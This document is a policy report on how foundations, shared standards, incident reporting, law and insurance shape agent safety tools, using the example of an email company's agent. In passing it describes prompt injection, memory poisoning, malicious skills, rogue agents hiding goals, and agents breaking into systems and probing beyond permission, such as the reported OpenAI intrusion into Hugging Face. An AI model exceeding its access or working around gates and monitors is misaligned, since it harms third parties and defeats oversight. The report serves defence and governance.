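Even a perfectly aligned model would leave some of the email company's problems unsolved. The model can't detect that a thief has taken over a supplier's mailbox if every message looks genuine. It also can't stop criminals from using a different model, and neither can the company. The company therefore still needs payment limits, restricted credentials and a person who can phone the supplier.

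Better tools don't remove the need for better models. After the July incident, researchers told Axios that stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). The agents in that incident had started inside an isolated environment.

The two kinds of protection work best together. If a model attempts something harmful in one call out of 10,000 and a gate misses 10% of such attempts, one call in 100,000 should do harm, assuming the attempts are unrelated to the gate's weaknesses. But a capable agent that keeps trying after a refusal may find the actions the gate misses, which would make the true rate higher. A team should therefore test its gate against an agent trying to get around it, and repeat the test whenever it switches to a more capable model.

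## How foundations, shared standards and incident reporting coordinate the work

A team that tests its gate against a determined agent may find a way past it that would also work at many other companies. The team can fix its own policy, but it has no routine way to warn the others. Competitors may also be reluctant to build on a tool that one of them owns. Companies and public bodies have set up several organisations to deal with such problems, mostly using the methods in this table.

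| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ownership | A company's project, including the rights to its name | A project that competitors can help to run | The donor may still employ the people who maintain it. |
| Shared descriptions and tests | Specialists' knowledge of risks and designs | Risk lists, specifications and tests | Vendors may claim more than a list or a test can prove. |
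| Incident reporting | Records of failures and near misses | Warnings, tests and policies that others can use | Companies may keep quiet. |

### What changes when a foundation owns a project

An open-source licence lets competitors use and change a gate, with or without a foundation. But the licence doesn't settle who owns the project's name, who approves changes to the official version, or who pays for shared work such as security audits.

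The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and Kubernetes, normally takes over a project's trademark, while contributors keep the copyright in their code. Trademark ownership matters if the donor later decides to restrict the software. When HashiCorp put Terraform under a restrictive licence, it kept the name, so the people who continued the open version had to call theirs OpenTofu. If a foundation had owned the name, HashiCorp could still have sold a restricted version, but only under a new name.

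Foundations usually separate funding decisions from technical ones. Member companies pay fees, and a governing board decides how to spend them. A technical committee, or the project's own maintainers, decides what goes into the code. The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up for agent software, follows this pattern. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes it as a directed fund, which is money held within the Linux Foundation for one purpose. Particle.news' *Industry Heavyweights Launch Agentic AI Foundation Under the Linux Foundation* reports that technical steering committees, not the funders, set the plans.

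A company without a vote can still have a lot of influence, because it can pay engineers to work on the parts it cares about. MCP's lead maintainer, for example, still works at Anthropic, which created the protocol and donated it. This helps the project, since few volunteers could do the job in their spare time. But if a donor reassigns its engineers, the foundation may own a name and a repository that nobody maintains. A foundation could have kept LLM Guard's name and accounts under neutral control after its maker was sold, but it would still have had to find someone to write the fixes.

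### Ten projects, two or three safety tools

The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) launched on 9 December 2025 with three projects: MCP from Anthropic, the agent goose from the payments company Block, and the AGENTS.md format from OpenAI. The gateway agentgateway became the fourth in June 2026. On 22 October, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced four more, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba, which brought the total to ten. The foundation had 305 member organisations by then.

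The table sorts the projects by their main purpose, using the short descriptions in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects*.

| Project | What it does | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connects agents to tools and data | Compatibility |
| Agent2Agent | Lets agents on different platforms exchange tasks | Compatibility |
| AGENTS.md | Gives coding agents instructions in a common format | Compatibility |
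| Agent Skills | Packages instructions and scripts for reuse | Compatibility |
| Open Responses | Lets one program work with several companies' models | Compatibility |
| OpenEnv | Gives training environments for agents a common interface | Compatibility |
| goose | Works as a complete agent | Agent |
| OpenSandbox | Runs agents and their code in isolation | Safety |
| agentgateway | Controls and logs traffic between agents and tools | Safety |
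| Agent Router | Directs traffic to models and tools, and manages access | Partly safety |

Two of the ten are safety tools, Agent Router is a borderline third, and six serve compatibility. Both safety tools also have other uses. *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026) presents OpenSandbox mainly as a way to manage the sandboxes in which AI companies train their models. None of the ten is a guardrail that looks for prompt injections.

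This count leaves out some of the Linux Foundation's work on agent safety. NVIDIA gave its sandbox, OpenShell, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which is also part of the Linux Foundation. The compatibility projects help safety tools too, since MCP gateways depend on a common protocol. But a common format can also spread attacks. A skill can contain scripts, so an attacker who hides malicious code in a popular skill could reach several companies' agents without rewriting it.

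Handing a project over to a foundation can take a while. The Agentic AI Foundation's list links to goose's code in a GitHub organisation that carries the foundation's initials, but the link for Agent Skills, a newer donation, leads to Anthropic's own organisation. Changing how a project is run gets harder as it grows, so the foundation has added an entry stage for young projects, called Sandbox, which has nothing to do with isolating agents. It might suit a small gate such as SafeClaw, whose future depends on one developer. Microsoft has been a leading member of the foundation since its launch, but its Agent Governance Toolkit isn't among the foundation's ten projects.

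### A list, a specification, a test and a certificate

Many companies imitate OpenAI's Chat Completions API, the format in which programs send requests to its models, and Willison (2025) counted "dozens of slightly incompatible implementations". On the day the Agentic AI Foundation launched, Willison wished it would provide a written specification of the format, with tests to show which products follow it. OpenAI later donated Open Responses, a specification based on a different OpenAI format.

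People in the industry often call all such documents "standards", but they prove different things:

- **A risk list** names things that can go wrong, such as an agent misusing its tools. A product can't pass or fail it.
- **A specification** states how something must behave. For example, it might require the host to block a tool call whenever the gate returns "deny". Microsoft's Agent Control Specification belongs here.
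- **A conformance test** checks a product against a specification. It could make the gate return "deny" and then check that no email left.
- **A certificate** is a statement, preferably from someone independent, that a particular product or company met stated requirements on a particular date.

Kubernetes is a good example of how a foundation can enforce a shared standard. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation lets a vendor call its product "Certified Kubernetes" only if the vendor has run a public set of conformance tests and submitted the results. The foundation can require this because it controls the name. Customers can run the same tests. However, the tests check compatibility, not security, so a certified product with careless settings can still be easy to attack.

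The best-known document about agent risks is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list that OWASP's security specialists published in December 2025. The examples on the right are invented.

| OWASP's risk | How it could happen at the email company |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in an email makes the agent send out invoices. |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent sends one supplier the same reminder 5,000 times. |
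| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent approves a payment with the finance director's login. |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to an email tool secretly copies every message to the tool's author. |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a script that arrived as an attachment. |
| Memory and context poisoning | A fraudster gets the agent to remember a false bank account for a supplier. |
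| Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message from the "warehouse agent" confirms a delivery. |
| Cascading failures | One agent's wrong price spreads through other agents into 300 orders. |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | The agent's confident summary persuades an employee to approve a fake invoice. |
| Rogue agents | The agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it and hides this from its supervisors. |

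The list gives buyers and sellers common names for these problems, and it helps a team that has considered only prompt injection notice risks from memory and suppliers too. Its categories overlap, because a single attack can hijack the agent's goal, misuse a tool and abuse a login. It also leaves out dangers that aren't specific to agents. For example, no category neatly covers the employee who has the agent pay for a delivery that never happened.

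### What "covers all ten risks" proves

Microsoft says its toolkit addresses all ten of these risks, and other vendors have reason to make similar claims. A vendor can truthfully say this if it has at least one feature for each risk, however weak the feature is.

Suppose three tools each face 1,000 attacks, 100 for each risk:

| Tool | Risks it covers | Attacks it stops for each of those risks | Total stopped |
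|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 out of 100 | 900 |
| B | 10 | 10 out of 100 | 100 |
| C | 3 | 95 out of 100 | 285 |

The same claim is true of tools A and B, although A stops nine times as many attacks as B. It isn't true of tool C, but C stops almost three times as many attacks as B. In practice, attacks wouldn't divide evenly among the ten risks, so C could stop even more than this or almost none, depending on which three risks it covers.

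Human-agent trust exploitation is probably the easiest risk for a vendor to claim it covers with only a weak feature. The vendor could cite its approval prompts, although people often approve those without reading them. It could also cite a feature that is off by default without disclosing that.

The claim does show that the vendor has read the list and thought about each item, so it is a reasonable start to a conversation. The email company could ask which attacks the vendor tried for each risk, how many succeeded, what settings it used and whether anyone else has repeated the test. Answers to those questions would be much better evidence than the claim itself.

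### OpenSSF, the Coalition for Secure AI and NIST

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another part of the Linux Foundation, works on the security of open-source software in general. It hosts SLSA, the specification that Microsoft's toolkit follows for its provenance records. SLSA defines levels, so a buyer can check a claim that software has reached a particular level.

Much of OpenSSF's newer work is about how AI affects software development. In November, OpenSSF (2026) announced a guide to finding and fixing software flaws with AI. It also supported a survey in which 58% of teams said they ship code faster than security reviews can keep up. The figure is worrying for anyone who installs other people's packages, including safety tools, but it doesn't measure how well teams control their agents.

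Technology companies including Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic formed the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards body. Its members write guidance on subjects such as AI supply chains and agent design. In 2025 they published principles for agents, including that people should remain accountable for agents, which should work within limits and be open to verification. These aims are sensible, but a company would have to turn them into precise rules before a gate could enforce them.

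NIST, the American government's standards and measurement agency, was still gathering ideas in early 2026. In January its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents. In February NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry standards and open protocols and to support research on agents' security and identity. In a concept paper that month, NIST also asked how companies should identify agents and decide what each one may access. It was also adapting its catalogue of security controls to cover AI systems, including agents.

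The request, the initiative and the concept paper contain questions and plans, not requirements, so a vendor can't truthfully cite them to claim that its gate "meets NIST's agent standard". NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies, but many follow it, so the terms and tests it eventually chooses could matter more than those chosen by a small industry group.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

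NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The alliance's members share open tools for securing AI and want defenders to have access to capable open models. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) puts the number of founders at about two dozen, while Muncaster's *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (2026) puts it at nearly 40. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, including Visa, BlackRock and Intel. Such fast growth suggests that joining took little work.

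Members soon announced contributions. According to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*, NVIDIA offered OpenShell and Garak, a program that scans models for weaknesses such as prompt injection. Microsoft offered PyRIT and RAMPART, which help testers attack an AI system and then turn what they find into repeatable checks. Red Hat started asago, a project that connects written requirements, such as those in the EU's AI Act, to controls on running agents.

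Some of these tools are older than the alliance. Amazon released its policy language, Cedar, as open source in 2023, and Microsoft released PyRIT in 2024. Listing them together may help people find them, but it isn't evidence of new joint work. Getting the tools to work together would be more impressive. Okta, which sells identity software, is trying to do this by building a way for agents inside OpenShell to connect securely to other applications.

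Critics immediately noticed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the security company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the biggest model developers "need to be at the table" and that the industry needs rules on liability for agents that exceed their instructions. Gene Moody of Action1, another security company, objected that anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can remove its safety controls. Moody is right, and an industry alliance can't do much about it, because its tools can help companies that want to control their own agents but can't stop a criminal from running an agent without them.

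Another complaint was that NVIDIA steered the alliance. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models, so it gains if more companies use those models. On 2 September, NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, which had been a partner since the launch. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation promised neutral governance for work across different vendors' products.

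The move addressed the complaint about NVIDIA better than the one about the missing laboratories. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the company's absence to the danger that people could turn open-weight models into weapons. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all models instead. The alliance calls open models and weights "foundational to secure AI" on its website, so a new owner doesn't settle the disagreement about what the alliance promotes.

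Anthropic and OpenAI don't object to the Linux Foundation itself, since both helped found its Agentic AI Foundation. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* lists them, along with Google, as backers of Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that coordinates fixes to important open-source software.

### From an incident to a shared control

The alliance's most ambitious plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting incidents that involve AI. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation published the draft for comment on 4 August. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), says existing systems for reporting software flaws don't suit agents, because when an agent finds and uses access it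 shouldn't have, there may be no faulty code to repair and no specific flaw to catalogue.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system accesses or exploits somebody else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so. They would also report some near misses. Members couldn't avoid a report by explaining that the agent meant no harm or believed it was in a simulation.

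Suppose the email company has joined SAFE, and its agent finds a supplier's password in an old message and uses it to look up an order in the supplier's system. The table combines the deadlines that Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report, on the assumption that they run from the day the company finds out.

| Deadline in the draft | What the company does | If it finds out on Monday 2 November |
|---|---|---|
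| As soon as possible | Tells the supplier | 2 November |
| 72 hours | Tells customers if there is a credible risk that their data got out | 5 November |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report | 6 November |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, if appropriate | 2 December |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs | 31 January |

The 30-day step is the least strict, because a company could delay publication for security, legal or investigative reasons. Deadlines also can't help until a company knows its agent is responsible, and in July OpenAI didn't know this at first.

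The company would have to keep its prompts, tool calls, logs, settings, approvals and a full timeline, along with the versions of the model and safeguards it used. A company without an audit log could hardly do this, so SAFE might give its members a reason to install one. A harness can miss what a program does after the agent starts it, so NVIDIA's Justin Boitano was too optimistic when he told Axios that the harness can serve as the flight recorder because it has a view of everything the agent does. The records are sensitive because prompts can contain customers' data.

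SAFE's reviewers would then look for the same failure in other members' reports. For unintended access to real systems, the draft's possible recommendations include blocking all network connections by default, listing the permitted targets, and stopping the agent automatically when its permissions are unclear. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and machine-readable policies. This would help small companies like the email company, which could download a rule that stops agents from using passwords they find in messages, without having the accident first.

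Near misses matter because they are more common than accidents. If each of 120 members had five near misses a year, and one in every hundred such events became a break-in, a single member would have a break-in about once every 20 years. Together, the members would have 600 near misses and about six break-ins to study every year. These numbers are invented, and real reports would be less complete. Careful companies would probably notice and report more than careless ones, so nobody could tell from SAFE's figures which members have the safest agents.

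### Confidential, but not protected

The Linux Foundation compares SAFE with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others voluntarily report unsafe situations. NASA removes names from the reports before adding them to its database. The Federal Aviation Administration, a separate agency that regulates aviation, normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report in time. *Flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from the technology vendor TinyFish, credits these protections for the system's more than one million reports.

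SAFE's first reports would be confidential, the exchange would focus on learning instead of blame, and no single vendor would control the findings. Government agencies could take part only as observers. But the draft gives companies no legal protection. Regulators and injured parties would keep their rights, so a supplier that sued the email company might be able to demand the records the company had preserved for SAFE. TinyFish expects this to make companies hold back.

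Boitano's flight recorder comes from accident investigation rather than voluntary reporting. In aviation, government investigators analyse the recorders and have legal powers to obtain evidence, while the voluntary system collects people's accounts of what happened. SAFE would ask companies for detailed evidence and honest reports, but without the investigators' legal powers or the voluntary system's protection from penalties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, includes enforcement and the anonymity of reporters among the main design choices. SAFE still needs work on both. The strongest penalty an industry exchange could plausibly impose is expulsion, and a company that fears a lawsuit might prefer expulsion to reporting.

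The drafters are more hopeful. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams already exchange information about attackers, often without special legal protection. However, a report to SAFE would often describe the company's own mistake, which is harder to share than information about an attacker.

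SAFE is still a proposal. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance listed the draft as its current request for comments, and nothing made public since then suggests that the exchange has started taking reports. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the best-known incidents of the summer, were not members of the alliance when it published the draft. They could still publish their own accounts, as both did in July, but SAFE's reviewers would not automatically get the underlying records.

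### Do these bodies duplicate one another?

Some of the efforts to secure open-source software do overlap. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) counts at least five projects and coalitions that companies and foundations announced within about two months: Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat; Athena, from the security company Chainguard; Akrites; OSERA, a financial industry group; and the Open Secure AI Alliance. All five aim to help repair the many flaws that AI tools now find in open-source software. Akrites, OSERA and, since September, the Open Secure AI Alliance all belong to the Linux Foundation or its member organisations, which should at least make it easier for them to divide the work.

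Poireault also describes how duplicate reports can burden maintainers. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that the Linux kernel's security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because different researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. The OpenSSL team, which maintains a widely used encryption library, said its security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to about 70. If several coalitions scan the same libraries and report separately, maintainers will have even more to read.

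MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of a system for outside researchers to report flaws in AI products to the people who can fix them. SAFE would instead mainly receive companies' reports about their own incidents. A common format would still help, because a researcher's finding and a company's incident may have the same cause. Two groups can also usefully study the same risk if they work independently, since one may notice what the other missed.

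Duplicate guidance is a more everyday problem for the email company. Its engineer could read OWASP's ten risks, CoSAI's principles and NIST's controls without knowing which items mean the same thing. In April 2026, eight initiatives agreed to work on this under the name MOSAIC, short for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination. MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization* lists the eight as CoSAI, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security, the SANS Institute, the research group BIML and two separate OWASP projects. The initiatives met for an afternoon in Washington and chose to coordinate through GitHub, with as little process as possible.

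OpenSSF announced in November that it had joined the group. It said one of the group's major goals was a map of the participating initiatives, aligned with existing frameworks and agreed definitions. A good map could show the engineer that OWASP's "tool misuse" and one of NIST's controls require the same test, so the company needs to run it only once.

MOSAIC's members remain fully independent, which probably made it easier for them to join but also means that MOSAIC can't make anyone withdraw a redundant document or change a definition. ISO, the international standards body, isn't on the founding list, although auditors already certify companies against its standard for managing AI. Unless ISO takes part, the engineer may have to work out how the standard's requirements relate to the map.

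## What gives companies a reason to adopt: cost, law, purchasing and insurance

Even with a complete map of the standards, the email company's engineer would have to persuade the finance director to pay for the work. A gate may be free to download, but someone has to write the policy, keep the supplier list up to date and deal with false alarms.

### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose a safety programme costs the company $50,000 a year, mostly in staff time. It reduces the company's expected losses, for example from stolen invoices, by $30,000. It also saves outsiders, including suppliers whose bank details might leak, $60,000. Society gains $40,000 a year (30,000 + 60,000 − 50,000), but the company loses $20,000 (30,000 − 50,000). A finance director who looks only at the company's accounts will turn the programme down.

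Economists call the outsiders' $60,000 an externality because it affects people who have no part in the decision. If the company had to bear a share *s* of the outsiders' losses, the programme would be worth 30,000 + 60,000*s* − 50,000 dollars a year to it, which is positive when *s* is more than a third.

Even if the law makes companies pay for all the harm they cause, a company may still bear less than that third of the losses, because many victims never learn whose agent harmed them. If only one loss in five leads to a successful claim, the company pays $12,000 of the $60,000 and still declines to adopt the tool.

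Liability is one of several ways to close the $20,000 gap:

| Change | Programme's yearly value to the company |
|---|---|
| None | −$20,000 |
| The company bears half of the outsiders' losses. | +$10,000 |
| A ready-made policy and free support halve the programme's cost. | +$5,000 |
| A customer who brings in $30,000 of profit insists on the programme. | +$10,000 |

Open-source tools save companies licence fees, but not the other costs of a safety programme. Few companies can estimate how much money they would lose to incidents with agents, because they have had too few incidents to judge from. A company that underestimates those losses may reject a programme that would have paid for itself.

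### Free riding

A company may also hold back because it expects others to do the work. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) models how much effort people put into a shared system when each considers only their own costs and benefits. More effort makes the system more likely to work, but each extra hour helps less than the one before, so each person stops when another hour is no longer worth it to them. The outcome depends on how the efforts combine, which Varian illustrates with the walls of a city.

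| Case | What protects the city | Whose effort decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The strength of one wall that everyone builds | The party that gains most for its costs, while the others do nothing |
| Weakest link | The height of the wall at its lowest point | The party that gains least for its costs, while the others match it |
| Best shot | The highest of several walls | The party that gains most for its costs, while the others do nothing |

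How well an open-source tool is maintained depends mostly on people's total effort or on the best single effort, because one person's fix can protect everyone who installs it. Suppose each maintainer of a gate costs $100,000 a year. A large cloud company would gain $150,000 from the first maintainer's work and $40,000 from a second's. A thousand smaller users would gain $300 each from the second. The cloud company hires one maintainer, but nobody hires a second, because no single user would gain more than $40,000, even though the work would be worth $340,000 in all. Free riding can therefore leave a tool with some maintainers but too few, all paid by one company.

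Running a tool is closer to the weakest-link case when companies' agents trust one another. Suppose three trading partners' agents act on each other's messages without further checks, so an attacker who takes over one agent can reach all three companies. Acting alone, the companies would work on their gates for two, eight and ten hours a week. In Varian's model, the two more careful companies would cut back to two hours each, because extra work achieves nothing while the third is easy to attack. Real companies would probably do more, since their gates also stop attacks that don't come through a partner. When companies' agents aren't connected, the model fits badly, and the main problem is again the harm each non-user does to outsiders.

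In the weakest-link case, a bigger group is less reliable if its members' costs differ, because it is more likely to include someone for whom safety is expensive. But Varian shows that members who all have the same costs and benefits choose the right amount of effort without any law.

Varian also shows that the two kinds of work need different liability rules. For total effort, a court can put the whole cost of a failure on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. In the weakest-link case, if one trading partner had to compensate the others for every break-in, the others would lose nothing from an attack and could neglect their own security. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took less than a set level of care. Each partner then has a reason to reach that level, provided that the others do. For this to work with agents, somebody has to define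 reasonable care, for example in a law, a contract or the conditions of an insurance policy.

The table compares the main incentives by whom they bind and what evidence they require.

| Incentive | Whom it binds | Evidence required | What an open-source tool can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's high-risk rules | Companies that make or use AI for listed purposes | Logs, human oversight and technical documents | Logs and approval steps |
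| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly companies that sell digital products | Security assessments and reports of exploited flaws | Source code and provenance records |
| US bills of late 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Government or outside evaluations | Tests that others can repeat |
| Government guidance | Nobody, unless a contract or court relies on it | None | Many of the recommended logs |
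| A customer's contract | The supplier that signs it | Whatever the customer asks for | Logs and test results, but no independent audit |
| Agent insurance | Companies that want the cover | Audits and simulated attacks | Controls for the auditor to test |

### European law

The EU's AI Act is taking effect in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its rules for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce the developer rules since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules for AI systems, which cover "high-risk" uses, were due to start the same day, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

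The postponed rules would do the most to encourage adoption of agent safety tools. They require high-risk systems to log events automatically, let a person oversee and interrupt them, and resist attempts to manipulate them. Companies that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. An open-source gate with an audit log could meet some of these requirements, but the company would still need to write its risk assessment. The Act exempts makers of most free, open-source components from the duty to give written information and technical help to companies that build high-risk systems, so those companies may have to document the gate themselves.

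The Act classifies systems mainly by purpose. An agent that chases late invoices isn't high-risk, even if it could delete the payroll records, but the same agent would be high-risk if the company used it to rank job applicants. Many agents that can do serious damage will therefore remain outside these rules even after 2027.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. OpenSSF names the law as one reason companies have less time to deal with flaws. Most other duties, including secure default settings and free security updates, start on 11 December 2027.

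Many open-source projects have no manufacturer in the ordinary sense, so the law has a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation that gives lasting support to software that companies use commercially, but doesn't sell that software itself. The Linux Foundation would probably be the steward of OpenShell. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with regulators and report some exploited flaws, but regulators can't fine it. People who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the law.

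The heavier duties fall on companies that sell products containing open-source code. Once these duties apply, a company like Red Hat, which supports NeMo Guardrails on its own platform, will have to check the components it includes. If it finds a flaw in one, it must tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. This directly addresses free riding by companies that profit from the code. But the law doesn't require anyone to install a gate, and the email company has no duties under it as long as it only runs the tool for itself.

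The EU's new product liability rules are due to apply from 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. An injured person won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. Only individuals can claim, mostly for injuries and damage to private property or data. The rules therefore wouldn't make the email company compensate its suppliers for their business losses, which are a large part of the $60,000.

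### Bills in the United States

Congress has spent much of 2026 debating who should pay when AI causes harm and who should test dangerous AI, without settling either question. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

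*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care resembles the negligence rule that Varian recommends. The draft would also override state AI laws, such as California's existing requirement that the largest developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents.

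Two days after Stan's report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations urged senators to keep the states' powers and require independent audits. They welcomed the AI companies' voluntary commitments to transparency but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

By December, there were three main proposals in Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they demand:

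- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, which has nothing to do with the SAFE incident exchange, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

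The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act relates most closely to the cost calculation above. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could have sought its repair costs from OpenAI after the July break-in. A developer that expected to pay such claims would have a stronger reason to use its production safeguards in tests too. But the bill is a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

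The email company doesn't develop models, so none of the three bills would directly give it a reason to run a gate. They could still affect it indirectly, because a developer that is liable for its model's actions might make a sandbox the default or require business customers to restrict what the model can do.

Hashim and colleagues report an earlier deadline from the White House, whose AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Open-source test suites could help these auditors, because a developer, an auditor and an outside researcher can all run the same attacks. Whether a system passed would depend on how well the model and its safeguards resisted those attacks, whether or not any of the safeguards were open source.

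### Guidance on containing agents

In late 2026, Canada's AI safety institute published guidance on containing AI agents. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes it as a playbook for keeping agents from doing harm beyond their assigned tasks. Organisations can adapt it to their own level of risk, which suits a company whose agent only drafts emails but also lets a careless company decide that its risk is low.

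The Canadian government is also spending $50 million to expand the institute and developing a certification programme for trusted AI, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*. A certificate could give companies more reason to follow the guidance if buyers started asking for one.

Cyber security agencies from five countries had already published joint advice in May. Their guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and covers organisations that design, build or run agents. TechInformed reports that it tells operators to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, and to log changes in an agent's identity or privileges. It also recommends several independent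 monitoring systems, so operators can check an agent's own reports against other records.

A typical open-source gate would supply only part of this. It can log the tool calls that pass through it, but usually not the model's reasoning or what the agent stored in memory. The company would need other tools for those, and the advice about independent monitoring is a good reason not to get them all from one supplier.

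These agencies can't fine a company that ignores their advice. But if an agent causes harm and the victim sues for negligence, the court has to decide what a careful company would have done, and published advice from five governments would be useful evidence. Guidance can affect the finance director's calculation before any new law passes, although it's hard to say by how much until courts have decided some cases.

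### Purchasing requirements

A large customer can set rules for its suppliers without waiting for a law. Suppose a supermarket chain buys from the email company and lets the two companies' agents exchange orders. The supermarket's contract could require a gate in enforcing mode, six months of logs and a quarterly test with a forbidden call. If the supermarket brings in more than $20,000 of profit a year and would otherwise leave, the email company has a reason to comply.

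An open-source tool can produce most of the evidence such a clause requires. The supermarket's engineers can run the same version of the gate and check that the policy blocks what the supplier says it blocks. They would still need assurance that the supplier's agents run behind that gate, which the code can't provide.

Buyers already have reasons to ask for evidence that agents can be controlled. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, says that many companies and government agencies are delaying their use of agents because agents are hard to control. It also cites NIST's AI centre as saying that security worries are holding back adoption in the US government. A vendor that can show good evidence of control might win these customers, and most sales departments find that more persuasive than a lower risk of harm to third parties.

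Governments are also large buyers. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* helps federal departments decide how to use agents, for example to check whether applications are complete and pass borderline cases to a person. If departments turned such advice into contract terms, their suppliers would have to follow it. Britain has done something similar for ordinary computer security since 2014 by requiring a basic certificate, Cyber Essentials, for some government contracts.

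Purchasing gives small buyers less influence. The email company can't make a major cloud provider fill in its questionnaire, let alone change a default. Customers also mainly protect themselves. The supermarket cares whether the agent leaks its orders, but it has little reason to ask whether the agent protects other suppliers' bank details.

### Insurance and the AIUC-1 certificate

Insurance can weaken a company's reason to be careful. Suppose the email company buys a policy that covers all its own losses from agents, and the premium doesn't depend on its safeguards. The safety programme would then save the insurer $30,000 a year and the company nothing, so the gap would grow from $20,000 to $50,000.

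An insurer can correct this by charging careful companies less. If the programme reduces expected claims by $30,000, a discount of that size brings the gap back to $20,000. To close the gap, the insurer would also need to expect savings on claims from outsiders, which are possible only if the company is liable to them. Insurance can therefore pass on the incentive that liability creates, but it provides little incentive where there is no liability.

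Some ordinary business insurance policies now exclude AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. This gives specialist insurers an opportunity to sell the missing cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC wanted to provide insurance, audits and certification for agents.

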